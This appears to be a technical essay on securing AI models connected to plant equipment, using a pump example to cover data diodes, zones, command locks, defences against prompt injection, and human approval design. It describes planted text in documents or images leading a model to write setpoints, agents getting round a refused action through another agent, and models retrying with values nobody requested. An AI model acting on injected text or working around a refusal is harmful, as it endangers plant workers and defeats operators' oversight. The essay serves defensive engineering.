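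Engineers have to find out everything a channel does before granting the assistant access to it. Suppose the controller for pump P-101 has one "command word", a number whose first binary digit starts the pump and whose second resets an alarm. If someone granted access to the command word so that the assistant could reset alarms, the assistant could also start the pump. To prevent this, engineers would have to reprogram the controller with a separate channel for the reset.

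### One-way transfer, zones and the NAMUR design

An assistant that only reads data doesn't need any path into the control network. Usually, the assistant's tool server pulls data by opening a connection to a system in the plant and requesting values, so the firewall has to let that connection in. A program inside the plant can instead push selected values out, perhaps every 15 minutes, and the assistant reads the copy. CISA and its partners prefer this push arrangement, or a broker (an intermediate server that passes the data on), because neither gives the AI system persistent inbound access. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through staging areas that people can audit.

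An ordinary firewall enforces the direction of traffic with software settings, which somebody can get wrong. A data diode enforces it physically. One common type has only a light transmitter on the plant side of a fibre-optic link and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. If a data diode is the only link, an attacker with full control of the model, the harness and the tool server couldn't make the P-101 assistant change the setpoint, but could still make it give a technician dangerous advice.

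Engineers can plan such connections using IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. They group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define the permitted paths between them, called conduits. P-101's controller and supervisory system might form one zone, the pressure switch's safety system a second, the data copies a third and the business network a fourth. A conduit would carry measurements from the control zone to the copies, but none would lead directly from the business network to the controller.

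Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants that follow the standards should have little risk from embedded AI, since communication out of a zone works only if someone has explicitly allowed it. This is a good argument about data leaving the plant, but a much weaker one about commands. An AI feature built into P-101's supervisory system is already in the controller's zone, so its setpoint changes don't have to cross a conduit. Where a conduit permits setpoint changes from an assistant, that permission alone allows 6.5 bar as well as 4.8 bar.

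NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has a design that treats outgoing data and incoming requests separately. In its NAMUR Open Architecture, measurements leave the plant over a second communication channel, with no effect on the automation system, according to NAMUR. The plant's existing control system stays as it is. The association's concept document, NE 175, has four companions, which NAMUR lists as follows:

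| Recommendation | Subject |
|---|---|
| NE 176 | A common information model for the data |
| NE 177 | Security zones and the security gateway |
| NE 178 | Verification of request |
| NE 179 | The aggregating server |

For P-101, the aggregating server would collect the vibration readings and describe them in the common format. The readings would then pass through the security gateway, which is meant to let data out of core process control without compromising that area's security, according to Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*. The assistant would sit outside core process control, in the area for monitoring and optimisation.

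Anything going the other way is a request. If the assistant suggests 4.8 bar, its message goes to a verification system, which checks the request before the core control system acts on it. The message can't go back through the measurement channel. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes NE 178 as detailed recommendations for administering and operating these systems. For P-101, a sensible check would cover the value, the step and the pump's alarms, and might also include asking an operator.

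With this separation, a configuration mistake in the measurement channel doesn't open a path for commands, as it could in a gateway that handles both reads and writes. Engineers then have to get the verification system right, and there is little published evidence about it. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) models the process using standardised digital descriptions of equipment, but this is not a record of use in a plant. The wider architecture was also still in development in March 2025, when IEB Media (2025) reported that NAMUR and two industry bodies had begun preparing it as an open standard.

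### Two setpoint requests

At ten o'clock on a Wednesday, pump P-101 has a setpoint of 4.6 bar and no active alarm. A logged-in operator asks the assistant for more pressure. The table shows how each layer handles two possible requests. For the 6.5 bar request, each row assumes that the earlier layers failed to stop it. The pressure switch stops the motor at 5.8 bar.

| Layer | Set P-101 to 4.8 bar | Set P-101 to 6.5 bar |
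|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request fits the instructions, so the model makes the call | The model will probably decline, but may not |
| Harness | The user is an operator, who approves the call | The user is still an operator, who may approve without noticing the number |
| Tool server | The value is in range, the step is 0.2 bar, and this is the hour's first change: accepted | Above 5.0 bar, and a step of 1.9 bar: refused |
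| Gateway | The channel has a write grant: accepted | Accepted if the gateway checks only channels, refused if it also checks values |
| Controller | Within its configured limits: accepted, and the pump speeds up | Above its maximum: refused |
| Interlock | The suction valve is open, so the interlock doesn't act | The same |
| Pressure switch | The pressure stays below 5.8 bar | The motor stops when the pressure passes 5.8 bar |

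If a request for 6.5 bar reached the last row, the pipe would be safe but the plant would lose its cooling water. A request for 5.5 bar could be worse in one respect, because it is above the permitted range but below the switch's limit. If the tool server and controller both let it through, the pump would run at 5.5 bar indefinitely. The safety system backs up only the part of the permission scope that its designers considered dangerous.

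The request for 4.8 bar passes every layer, and none of them checks whether it is wise. In a centrifugal pump, pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed and power with the cube. Going from 4.6 to 4.8 bar requires about 2% more speed and 7% more power, on a pump whose vibration has been climbing for three weeks. The vibration is still just below the alarm limit, so the rule about active alarms doesn't block the request. Catching the problem requires a person who has looked at the trend or a stricter rule set in advance.

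After a commanding call is refused, the model may retry with a legal value that nobody asked for, as in the earlier example of 5.4 bar. The harness should instead stop and return the question to the operator. Automatic retries are useful when the assistant is only searching a manual.

Silently changing a value to the nearest permitted one can hide an operator's mistake. A controller that changes 6.5 to 5.0 stays within its limits, but the operator may have meant to set a different pump, and would have noticed if the controller had rejected the value.

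### Two commanders, failures and overrides

Two legitimate users can give P-101 conflicting orders. For example, an operator lowers the setpoint to 4.5 bar because of a leaking joint, and a minute later the assistant carries out a colleague's earlier request for 4.7 bar. Both values are permitted, so without further protection the later command replaces the operator's setpoint.

Du and colleagues recommend that everything that can change an instrument's state, including agents, operator screens and scripts, share one lock. Only the program that holds the lock may send commands, and the lock should sit as close to the equipment as possible. A lock inside the harness can keep one assistant from issuing two commands at once, but it can't stop a person at a control panel from issuing another.

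BAIT MCP sends commands to an existing server whose single slot for operations acts as such a lock. While a measurement procedure occupies the slot, the server refuses any write from the agent but still answers its reads. Du and colleagues point out that the lock covers only commands that go through that server. It can't detect a second program with its own connection, or an operator moving a motor by hand.

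The lock also needs an expiry time, because the program that holds it may crash. But the assistant could take the lock, stall for ten minutes and then send its command after the lock has expired and passed to the operator. To guard against this, the engineers can number each lock as they issue it and have the controller or gateway reject commands that carry an old number, even if the assistant's software still treats the lock as valid.

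An operator who needs to stop the pump shouldn't have to wait for a lock. Du and colleagues let an operator override the agent's control immediately and also revoke its lock. The override has to last, because if the operator lowers the pressure while the assistant is still working towards 4.7 bar, the assistant may raise the setpoint again an hour later. After an override, the assistant's write access should stay off until a person restores it.

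When a check breaks down, the software should fail closed, meaning it refuses the request. A range check can fail to do this if it receives NaN ("not a number"), a special value that many programs use for results such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the rule "refuse if below 4.0 or above 5.0" lets NaN through, while "accept only if at least 4.0 and at most 5.0" refuses it.

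Failing closed should block the assistant's requests without interrupting control of the pump. If the gateway loses power, P-101's controller should keep holding 4.6 bar, and operators should still be able to change the setpoint from their own screens. CISA and its partners ask for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control.

Temporary changes need extra care. If the assistant lowers the pressure to 4.4 bar for a 70-minute test and the gateway fails halfway through, the gateway also blocks the command to restore the original pressure, and the pump stays at 4.4 bar. A better design puts the whole test in the controller as a fixed routine that restores the old value by itself. The assistant then requests the routine and supplies only the pressure and duration, within limits. Du and colleagues recommend this form for any repeated procedure.

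Du and colleagues warn that an unanswered request may still have gone through, so after a lost reply the tool server should read the setpoint back before doing anything else.

### What the limits cost

One-way transfer delays the data. If the plant sends values every 15 minutes, the assistant's latest reading may be 15 minutes old. This hardly matters for P-101's vibration, which at its recent rate of increase rises by less than 0.001 mm/s in that time. But someone who relies on an old reading to tell whether the pump has stopped could be injured. The assistant should show the time of every reading and send people to a live display for anything that depends on the equipment's current state.

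Engineers also have to choose in advance which data to send, and some measurements are recorded only on request. Du and colleagues describe accelerator signals that instruments sample too fast to store continuously, so the control system captures them only when asked. A detailed vibration recording at P-101 might also need a request. An assistant behind a data diode can't trigger the recording, but a gateway that grants access channel by channel could allow that one trigger and nothing else.

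Permission lists take work to write and maintain. A site with 300 pumps, each with 12 readable channels and one writable one, has 3,900 entries to get right, and every modification to the plant may change some of them. Standard equipment greatly reduces this work. Dozens of stations at the Advanced Photon Source describe their devices in the same format, so one tool server can serve them all. A site with controllers from six manufacturers, built over four decades, will need much more work. Expiry dates keep old grants from piling up, but a tool will occasionally stop working because its grant has expired.

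Old equipment most constrains where permissions can be enforced. According to Instrumentation.co.za, older plants usually lack modern interfaces, which is one reason NAMUR added a side channel. Many old controllers also have no access control. The original form of Modbus, a 1979 industrial protocol still in wide use, cannot verify who sent a command, so a controller that uses it may execute commands from any computer that can reach it. Limits based on the sender's identity then have to be enforced in front of the controller, and the network has to block every other route to it.

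A gateway can make up for some of this. Modbus messages contain a code for the operation and an address for the variable, so the gateway can pass reads, block most writes and check the values in the rest. The engineers have to know how the controller stores each number. If P-101's controller stores pressure in hundredths of a bar, 4.8 bar arrives as 480, and a gateway configured for tenths would read it as 48 bar and reject it. An error in the opposite direction could let a dangerous value through.

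For P-101 alone, write access probably isn't worth these drawbacks. Operators change its setpoint a few times a year, and typing 4.8 at a screen takes ten seconds. A read-only assistant with pushed data can still search the manual and follow the vibration trend. Write access is easier to justify at a site with hundreds of similar machines that need frequent small adjustments, because the engineers can test one scope carefully and use it for all of them.

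## Keeping retrieved text and images from triggering commands

The permission scope for P-101 lets a logged-in operator change the setpoint through the assistant, within limits that don't depend on why the model made the request. Suppose the operator asks only for a summary of a supplier's document, but a sentence in the document leads the model to request 4.8 bar. The tool server accepts the request because it comes from an operator's session and the value is in range. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

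This is prompt injection, and images can cause it as well as text. The term usually refers to an attack in which somebody plants the text. A document written in good faith could have a similar effect, since supplier bulletins often tell engineers to adjust equipment.

### One stream for instructions and documents

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe how the harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Before every run, software joins the list into one string. A page of the manual therefore reaches the model in the same string as the rule "change the pressure only when an operator asks". The string includes the marks of origin, but nothing forces the model to respect them.

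Many people can add to the text the assistant reads about pump P-101. The supplier writes the bulletins, contractors type notes on work orders, and anyone with a marker pen can write on a label that a technician later photographs. In a read-only session, planted text can produce bad advice but can't operate the pump. In a session with `write_setpoint` and no outside documents, only the operator supplies requests. The danger to the equipment comes from combining outside documents with `write_setpoint` in one session.

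Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to ignore planted instructions or by filtering the text for them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. It found that 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o, but only 6.8% against one using Claude Sonnet 4. One attack in 15 is still far too many for a tool that moves machinery, and determined attackers adapt. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks succeeded every time against a combination of two such training methods. Twelve other defences that only lower the odds of a successful attack were about as easy to defeat.

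Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the premise that nobody has solved this. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read outside documents, access a sensitive system and change that system's state should have supervision, such as human approval. At P-101, `write_setpoint` gives the agent the last two abilities, because the controller is a sensitive system and the tool changes its state. The engineers can either keep outside documents out of that session or have someone supervise it.

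The easiest way to follow the rule is to use two sessions. The operator reads the bulletin with a read-only assistant, then opens a fresh session that has `write_setpoint` but no documents, and types in the setpoint. Meta offers no measurements of how well the rule works, and warns that it doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Fixed menus and fixed plans

Some tasks need both reading and acting, and copying numbers between sessions gets tedious at a site with 300 pumps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out six designs for such cases. All follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

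In the most restrictive design, the model receives the user's request and picks from a fixed menu of actions written by developers, such as "show the vibration trend" or "open the latest bulletin". The results go to the user and never return to the model, so text in a bulletin can't influence the choice, but the assistant also can't answer a question about what the bulletin recommends. The separation fails if a user pastes part of the bulletin into the request. A related design deletes the request once the model has turned it into a query, so pasted text can't shape the reply, though it may already have shaped the query.

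With a fixed plan, the model writes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside material. Results can fill blanks in those calls but can't add new calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Planted text in a calendar entry could change the body of the email but not the recipient, which the plan has already set. For P-101, the plan might be to read the bulletin and then call `write_setpoint` with a blank for the pressure. The bulletin couldn't make the assistant start the pump, but it would still supply the pressure value.

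*PlanGuard* (2026) instead has a planner, isolated from outside content, list the actions the task should need. Later checks compare what the agent tries to do with that list.

### One model reads and another acts

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation, usually called the dual LLM pattern. An acting model plans the work and calls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reading model processes that text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answer under a name such as `$PRESSURE`. The acting model can use that name in a tool call without receiving the answer, and the software substitutes the answer when the call runs.

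For large collections, the harness can run a separate reading model on each document and accept only a yes or no from each. If a technician wants to know which of 200 old work orders mention a seal failure, a note planted in one of them can falsify the answer for that work order but can't affect the answers for the other 199.

Hiding retrieved text from the acting model doesn't make a value taken from that text safe. Costa and colleagues found that without rules on what data could go into a tool call, every planner they tested, including their own, allowed practical attacks.

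### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, adds such rules. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, the acting model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule checks those records and allows or denies the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, planted text can still cause confidential data to be sent in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from.

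FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, also labels data. In one version the label W lists everyone who could have written a value. If the software derives z from x and y, then

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

so a value derived from several sources is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who could have written any of them. Suppose only engineers can edit P-101's procedures, while engineers and contractors can both write on work orders. A pressure that the model works out from the two carries the label {engineers, contractors}. A rule that `write_setpoint` accepts only values written by operators would refuse it.

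Labels have to stay with the data when the assistant saves it. If the P-101 assistant uses `save_note` to store a sentence from a bulletin and the label is lost, the assistant may treat the supplier's words as the plant's own in next week's session.

Nikolaou and colleagues move part of the checking to before the first tool call. Their software converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A rule for P-101 could be

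AG(call_write_setpoint ⇒ value_trusted)

where AG means "on every path, at every step". Another rule could require approval before the write. If the plan breaks a rule, the acting model gets a description of the failing path and can repair the plan. For equipment this has an obvious attraction, since a rejected plan can't leave a job half done. The check treats anything uncertain as untrusted, however, so it will also reject some harmless plans.

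### Rules on the calls themselves

Shi and colleagues keep the agent's single stream and put a check between the agent and its tools. Their system, Progent, allows only the tools and arguments on a list. A language model drafts the list from the user's request before any outside text arrives. If an operator asks for a summary of a bulletin, the list might contain only `search_manual`.

A fixed list would stop many legitimate tasks, so the model can propose a new one as results come in. Let A(P) be all the calls that the current list P permits and A(P′) those that the proposed list P′ permits. A solver, which is ordinary deterministic software, checks whether

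A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new list takes effect at once unless it permits something extra, in which case it needs approval. A bulletin might lead the model to propose adding `write_setpoint`, but the solver would classify that as an expansion no matter how reasonable the proposal sounded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that planted text could loosen the rules through the update mechanism. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions.

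### What the tests found

The results below come from different tasks and models, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| System | Test | Tasks still completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as run by Nikolaou and colleagues | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 49 | No attacks in this run |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 8% more than a basic planner under enforced rules, with GPT-4o | None |
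| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo | About as many as without it | 1.0%, down from 39.9% |
| Progent | ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios | About as many as without it | 3.9%, down from 70.3% |
| Prudentia (Kolluri and colleagues) | AgentDojo with no human approvals, using o3-mini | 59.1%, against 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent | None, by design |
| Prudentia | WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks | 50.0% to 85.4%, never fewer than the basic agent | None, against 14.6% to 61.1% for the basic agent |
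| *PlanGuard* | InjecAgent | Few false alarms reported | 0.0% |

CaMeL shows most clearly how much protection can reduce task completion: it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Of the other tasks, 22 failed under both CaMeL and its extension because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model than the small Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better on these. Both systems blocked another 17 on security grounds, although there was no attack. Kolluri and colleagues say strict designs reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it lets the unprotected agent act freely, when in practice a person would have to approve its consequential actions.

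Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, tries to reduce the number of human approvals by giving the planner the security rules in advance. With o4-mini, it needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The result of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo depends partly on the assumption that a human reviewer would stop every malicious call. The WASP result is stronger evidence because the agent needed no approvals on that benchmark. But the WASP tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what it reads.

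Progent's 1.0% attack success rate was measured in a deliberately lax setup that approved every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the expansions, which made up only 6% of updates, the rate fell to zero. Without review, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

None of these benchmarks includes a controller or a maintenance manual. The mechanisms should transfer to maintenance, since a rule limiting an argument works the same way for a pressure as for a bank account. The completion rates may not transfer, because maintenance often requires following instructions in a document, and separation handles such tasks worst.

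### A supplier bulletin for P-101

Suppose the pump's supplier sends a 20-page bulletin that recommends running at 4.8 bar instead of 4.6. The engineers use separate reading and acting models, and the only thing that may pass between them is a form with four fields:

| Field | What it may contain | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bulletin apply to P-101? | Yes, no or unclear | Software also compares the model number with the plant's equipment register |
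| Recommended pressure | 4.0 to 5.0 bar in steps of 0.1, "none" or "outside range" | The operator confirms it before any write |
| Reason | Flow, seal, cavitation or other | The operator's screen displays it |
| Page | A whole number from 1 to 20 | Software opens that page of the original |

The work then goes like this:

1. The operator types: "Does the new bulletin change the pressure for P-101? If so, prepare the change."
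2. The acting model, which has received only this request and its standing instructions, writes the plan. It names the pump, the form, the operator's confirmation and one `write_setpoint` call.
3. The reading model receives the bulletin and the blank form. It has no tools and no network connection.
4. Ordinary software checks the completed form and discards it if any entry doesn't fit. It doesn't pass the faulty text on as an error message, because that would reopen the route.
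5. The harness shows the operator the form beside the original page. The operator confirms 4.8 or types another number, and the software records the operator as the source of the value.
6. The harness calls `write_setpoint`, and the range and rate checks apply as usual.

There are 3 × 13 × 4 × 20 = 3,120 possible forms, so the whole bulletin can pass on less than 12 bits of information. If the bulletin contained a request for the model to start a pump or raise an alarm limit, no field could carry it. The reading model may also write a free-text summary for the operator's screen, as long as the summary never enters the acting model's context.

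### When a permitted field holds a false value

Suppose the 4.8 bar applies only to pumps with a larger impeller. The reading model misses the table's heading and returns "yes, 4.8, flow, page 3". Every entry is permitted, and the plan runs as written. If the model number covers both impeller sizes, the register check also passes. The range and step checks accept 4.8 bar as before, so only the operator's confirmation can stop the change. A forger could get the same result by changing one digit in the bulletin.

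Costa and colleagues suggest that a security policy might let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text feed into a consequential action, since the text then has only one bit of influence. That seems reasonable for sorting email, but the amount of information a field can carry is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In a pump house, the answer to "Has the technician finished?" is also one bit, and if it is wrong, someone could lose a hand.

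Images pose the same problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner never receives the screen. It writes one plan with branches for what might appear, and a separate vision model reports what is there. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, the separated system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Running the planner once, as CaMeL does, used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the unprotected agent. Running it again at every step, as FIDES does, used 29.6 times as many.

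The design ruled out injected commands, but misleading images could still make the vision model report something false, sending a legitimate plan down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing the report with the web page's underlying structure and by asking a second model, but their attacks got past both checks.

A photographed nameplate on P-101 could mislead in the same way. If the plan includes the instruction "offer 4.8 bar if the plate shows the larger impeller", whether the software offers that pressure depends on a plate that may be wrong or dirty. The software should take the impeller size from the equipment register and use the photograph only to raise a query when the two disagree.

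Kolluri and colleagues state that data tracking protects against attacks, not against a model's own misreadings. It can replace human approval only where that approval was there for security. Their time-saving alternative, in which a person declares a whole document trustworthy, also needs care in a plant. One such decision replaces ten approvals for a ten-item to-do list, but for P-101's bulletin it would cover 20 pages that the operator probably hasn't read. It is safer to have the operator confirm the single number.

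An operator who compares the confirmation form with page 3 will catch a misread table but not a forged page, because the form will match the forgery. If nobody was expecting the bulletin, someone should call the supplier using a number from the plant's own records.

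## Human approval before an action

If the assistant misreads a bulletin, the wrong pressure can pass every automatic check at P-101, leaving the operator's confirmation as the last safeguard before it reaches the pump. Plants have good reason to rely on such confirmations, because an action that can't run until a person allows it is outside the assistant's action authority. But the operator may spend five minutes checking the action before clicking "approve", or may click without thinking.

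### What counts as approval

An approval is a recorded human decision that allows one specified action to run. The action can't run until somebody makes that decision. Three weaker arrangements can look like approval.

Notification, a chance to intervene, and earlier agreement to a similar action don't count as approval. By the time an operator reads that P-101 is now running at 4.8 bar, the pressure has already changed. With a chance to intervene, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, so a setpoint change with a ten-minute delay can take effect while the operator is at lunch. An operator who approved 4.7 bar on Monday hasn't approved 4.8 bar on Thursday, after three more days of rising vibration.

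Software also wrongly treats earlier agreement as approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides in place of the user whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may run a command. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. For example, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

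Du and colleagues say that an approval the agent remembers must not replace the authorisation record. If the P-101 assistant's notes include "operator is happy with 4.8 bar", the tool server should ignore the note and look for an approval of that particular call.

### What a valid approval contains

The person needs enough information to decide, and the software needs enough to tell whether the decision still applies. For P-101, the record should contain:

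- the target, by equipment number and location
- the proposed change, meaning the exact call with all its arguments and what it will do to the equipment
- the present state of the equipment, with the time of each reading
- the evidence for the change, with links to the trend or the manual page
- an expiry time.

Just before execution, the software makes a fresh check. Let a* be the approved call, tₑ the expiry time and C the conditions that the approver relied on, such as an open suction valve. The tool server runs a call a at time t only if

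a = a*, t ≤ tₑ, C is true at time t, and the approval is unused.

The last condition covers the earlier example, in which a lost reply led the client to repeat `start_pump` after a technician had stopped the pump. The first start used up the approval, so the second request fails.

The fresh check matters because the plant can change between approval and action. Suppose an operator approves a start at 14:00, someone closes the suction valve at 14:04, and a network fault delays the call until 14:06. The approval hasn't expired, but the pump is no longer in the state that the operator approved. The check is best done in the controller, because a check in the harness leaves a few seconds in which the valve could still move. Even in the controller, software can check only the conditions it has inputs for, and P-101 has no sensor that would detect someone's hand on the coupling.

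### A poor request and a good one

Suppose the plant has given its assistant access to `start_pump` despite official advice against it. One morning, maintenance staff stop P-101 to replace its seal. That afternoon, an operator in the control room asks the assistant to restore full cooling flow. The operator can't see the pump house, and a colleague may still be working on the pump.

| | Poor request | Good request |
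|---|---|---|
| Target | P-101 | Cooling-water pump P-101, pump house 2, east side |
| Change | Run `start_pump`? | Start the motor from standstill and hold 4.6 bar |
| Present state | Not shown | Stopped since 09:10. Suction valve open at 13:58. Seal replacement permit handed back at 13:42 |
| Not known | Not shown | Whether anyone is at the pump now. Last confirmation that the area was clear: 13:42 |
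| Evidence | "Needed to restore flow" | Flow trend since 09:00, with a link to the restart procedure |
| If it goes wrong | Not shown | The shaft could injure someone at the coupling, and stopping the pump would not undo that |
| Expiry | None | 14:10, for one start |
| Choices | Allow, deny, always allow | Reject, or approve after entering the name of the person at the pump who confirmed that it is clear |

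The row for unknowns does the most to protect the colleague. The permit record is correct, but a technician who handed back the permit at 13:42 might have returned for a forgotten torch. The good request gives the operator a reason to check by radio. It also shows whether the action is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends including this in permission prompts.

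If the permit were still open, the assistant shouldn't request approval. Software should refuse the action automatically, because no would be the only acceptable answer. The technician's padlock remains the real protection in either case, and no approval should lead anyone to remove it.

### How Osprey asks for approval

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an approval mechanism built for control systems. Osprey writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, showing which steps supply input to others. In planning mode, the user sees the whole plan and can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Many other agents choose one tool call at a time, which leaves few natural points for a person to step in.

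With approval enabled, Osprey pauses a second time before any side effect and shows the user the plan, program code or memory operation it is about to carry out. The user can again approve, edit or reject it. Osprey saves the full state of the session while it waits, so work can resume from the same point. Read-only analyses can run without side effects, while operations that write to a control system need explicit approval under the site's policy.

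The second stop is necessary because a plan can include values that haven't been calculated yet. A plan for P-101 might be to read the trend, look up the manual, calculate a new pressure and write the result. The operator reviewing this plan sees only "write the result of step 3" as its last step. The value, 4.8, isn't known until the calculation is done, so approving the write before then is of little use.

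Restoring a saved session restores the software's state, but the pump's condition may have changed in the meantime, so a plant would still need to check it again after a long pause. An edited call should go through the same range checks as the original, because an operator changing 4.8 to 4.7 could accidentally type 47.

Users can switch planning mode and adjust the approval settings during a session by typing short commands. This is convenient for data analysis. For equipment commands, a plant should fix the approval setting outside the session, because otherwise a user could turn approval off with one typed line and give the assistant more authority to act.

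### One call, a whole plan or a class of actions

Approving each call lets a person make the most specific decisions but also interrupts them most often. Approving a plan requires one longer review and shows the person how the steps fit together. If the plan lists every call with its final arguments, the person has in effect approved several specified actions at once. The assistant makes any choices the plan leaves open, so those choices count as part of its action authority.

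*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives an example of an open plan, in which an agent runs series of experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before each series, an approval card shows the sample wells the agent may use, the objective, the injection budget and the method, which software has already checked against the instrument's limits. After one approval, the agent submits experiments without asking again, and software checks each one against the approved limits. If the person declines, nothing reaches the instrument.

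The card permits a limited set of actions for a short time, which seems reasonable when a bad choice mostly wastes a sample. A similar card for pump P-101 might allow setpoints from 4.5 to 4.7 bar during a two-hour test, but it shouldn't allow "starts as needed", because whether a start is safe depends on who is at the pump at that moment.

Approving a class of actions in advance saves the most time, but people find it hard to do well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for kinds of consequences before an agent began work. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled a decision in advance. The other 114 required the software to ask later, when users tended to say yes. Under these policies, 148 actions that went beyond the task still ran, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

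Classes of pre-approved actions also tend to grow broader. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad in practice. A rule that always allows `write_setpoint` would be the same mistake at P-101, because it would not limit the pressure.

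### Does approval keep the assistant advisory?

An assistant is advisory if its output changes equipment only when a person decides to act on it. A vendor could therefore argue that even an assistant with `start_pump` is advisory, provided that a person approves every start. Formally this is correct. Whether the approval also protects anyone depends on four premises:

1. The person understands the proposal.
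2. The person has time to consider it.
3. The person can refuse, and the refusal holds.
4. Repetition hasn't worn the person down.

Most of the evidence about these premises comes from software work, where the person approving is usually a developer at a screen.

Approvers often misunderstand a request because it describes a command and leaves out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Thirty-one involved approval prompts that gave people too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The command `start_pump` is much easier to understand, but the operator can't tell from its name who is in the pump house.

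An operator's decision may depend on how an approval request arranges the facts as well as on which facts it omits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment that tests these effects separately. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, using one of four interfaces. The conventional interface omitted the arguments, the policy and the history. Two other interfaces contained identical facts, but one organised the history by time and the other by cumulative consequences. A plant could compare its own request designs in the same way, counting how many unsafe requests operators approve with each.

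The second premise is that people have time to check each request. If a site's assistants make 200 requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes, approvals take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one person's shift. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people become less involved as work gets longer. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

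Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. "In the loop" is also a broader category than approval. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the sample doesn't show how many maintenance actions people approved.

The direct evidence that a reviewer's rejection stops an action is encouraging. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models on 100 simulated retail cases each. A reviewer rejected an action in every case, and no rejected action took effect. With this many cases, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

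A refusal can block one call without preventing the outcome the person objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem of agents that find another way to act after a person refuses. Suppose the operator rejects the start of P-101 because a colleague is at the pump. The assistant then saves a note that P-101 is available, and the separate load-balancing agent starts it. The pump is now running even though nobody overrode the refusal of `start_pump`. After a refusal, the harness should block every call that could lead to the same result until a person reopens the decision. The operator also needs the standing to refuse while production waits, which an interface cannot provide.

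The evidence on repeated approvals weakens the vendor's argument most. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and later in 2026 gave the figure as 97%. A high rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands probably deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of plans, which is stronger evidence. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people also seem to read them more carefully than a stream of single commands.

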